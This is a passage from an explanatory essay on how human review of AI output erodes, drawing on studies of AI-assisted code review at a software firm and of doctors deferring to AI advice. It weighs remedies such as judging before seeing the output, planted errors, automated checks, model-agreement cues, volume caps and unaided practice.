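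Both studies concern a visual skill that doctors still use while the AI is running, since they have to steer the camera and look at the screen. An accountant who has a model write every summary gives up much more of the task. She might lose more skill than these doctors, but there is no way to estimate how much from colonoscopy.

### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

The experiments with doctors lasted an hour or so, while reviewers at work face a growing volume of output for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers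 and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
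| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. But the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

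The obvious signs of bad code didn't increase. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviews may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human reviewers may never have caught many serious errors, so less review made little difference. Errors may also have gone unnoticed, since developers can reverse a faulty change only after somebody finds the fault. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and can't show whether the code will be harder to maintain.

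Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the study can't establish exactly how large AI's effect was. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and didn't limit spending on them. Even so, the study shows how review can decline without anyone deciding to abandon it. The measure of success was the number of merged pull requests, which looked excellent throughout.

### Judging before seeing the output

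Neither training reviewers nor explaining a model's reasoning to them is enough to ensure that they catch its errors. The 20-hour course didn't protect the Pakistani doctors from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped a little. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased AI recommendations. Changing how reviewers work may be more effective.

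A reviewer can't defer to an answer she hasn't seen, so an organisation could have her record her own judgment before showing her the model's. If she does the whole task, this takes as long as working without the model, plus the time to compare the two answers. It could still be worthwhile for a grave decision, where the model's purpose is to provide a second opinion.

Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion before judging a case with doctors who judged first, and found no significant difference in overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI was better than the average doctor and the researchers hadn't planted errors in its advice, so deferring to it tended to raise a doctor's score. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether judging first helps people catch mistakes.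 The AI's opinion also may not have been independent when the doctor went first, because the AI could read the doctor's answer and seems to have been influenced by it despite instructions to analyse the case separately.

The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, yet they gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Recording a judgment therefore doesn't stop people from abandoning it, but it lets an organisation see who changed their mind and whether they should have. A quicker version is to judge only the item that matters most. The accountant could list the deposits in the ledger and decide which month each belongs in before she opens the model's summary.

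### Planted errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' miss rate by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. Evans and colleagues showed that this is possible in a working clinic. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted scan, and the researchers kept the results out of official records. They suggest using the method for routine quality checks.

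The main drawback of planting errors is the preparation. The researchers had to create fictitious patients with matching histories and records, which they describe as challenging. Reviewers also spend time checking work that nobody needs, and the organisation must make sure that a planted error never reaches a client.

Small tests measure miss rates imprecisely. The radiologists missed 15 of 50 planted cancers, so their true miss rate could reasonably have been anywhere from about 19% to 44%. A small firm that plants ten errors a year would learn little beyond whether its reviewers are reading at all. The planted errors must also resemble those the model makes. If a firm plants only spelling mistakes and impossible dates, its measured miss rate will be misleadingly low and won't show how often reviewers miss deposits in the wrong month.

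Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful, because they make errors less rare and remind reviewers that someone is checking their work. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people missed fewer targets in a laboratory search task when a camera was recording them. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the task did not involve reviewing AI output, so a firm should treat any extra care as only a possible benefit.

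### Automatic checks of citations and sums

Software can look up every cited case and add up every column, and it remains just as thorough when errors are rare. Once a firm has paid for the software and access to a reliable database, each check costs almost nothing. The reviewer can then spend her time on what the software can't judge. Software has already proved useful for arithmetic. When models found the right facts for heart-risk calculations but calculated badly, a spreadsheet was used for the calculations instead.

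It's harder for software to judge whether a source supports a claim than to confirm that the source is real. Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues judged that only 60.6% of CORA's individual citations supported its answers. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when doctors judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they judged that none did. But wrong answers with a supporting source were the ones that most often persuaded doctors to give up a correct answer. A program that only confirmed that the sources were real could have made those answers look even more trustworthy.

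A Mondaq article suggests having a different AI system check the output. The software company that He and colleagues studied did something similar on a large scale, but the study measured how many pull requests the automated reviewers covered, not how many errors they caught.

### Directing attention to doubtful cases

A reviewer with limited time could concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Models are often poor at identifying their own likely errors, so *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial reported in June 2026, used other models instead. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light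 for each recommendation. Each rating was an average across three models from different families.

The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most direct evidence that a practical measure can reduce the harm from wrong advice. It needs only a few extra model runs per case, a small expense compared with a doctor's time. Because the same doctors saw both the traffic light and the general accuracy figure, the trial can't separate their effects.

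The test may also have been easier than real work. The researchers deliberately added the errors to ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. When models make the same mistake for the same reason, all three could give a wrong answer a green light. A reviewer who has learned to trust the lights might then be less likely to check the answer than one who had never seen them. An organisation could guard against this by having someone fully check a random sample of the green cases, and stop relying on the lights if too many are wrong.

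### Limits on volume and unaided practice

A cap on how much one person may approve in a day directly addresses reviewers' lack of time, but the organisation must then either hire more reviewers or use less of what the model produces. To keep human comments on 39% of pull requests, the software company would have needed about twice as many reviewers, or about twice as many comments from each one. The Mondaq article similarly warns law firms not to promise much lower fees without leaving time for proper review.

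He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. They studied a company whose output grew beyond what its reviewers could handle, but they didn't test a cap. A cap could also fail if the reviewer still skims, or if a manager judged on output keeps raising it. It would work best alongside planted errors, which would show whether the extra time was reducing the miss rate.

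Unaided practice is meant to preserve the skill that review depends on. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The accountant could prepare four of her forty summaries herself each month, rotating through her clients so that she eventually covers them all. She would lose about a tenth of the time the model saves her. If she also had the model summarise those four ledgers, she could compare its summaries with her own and learn something about its current error rate.

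The colonoscopy studies don't test this remedy, because they didn't compare doctors who kept practising without AI to doctors who didn't. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than less experienced ones. This offers some indirect support, but the experienced radiologists had years of practice. A few unaided cases a month may not build that skill in a trainee who has used a model from her first day.
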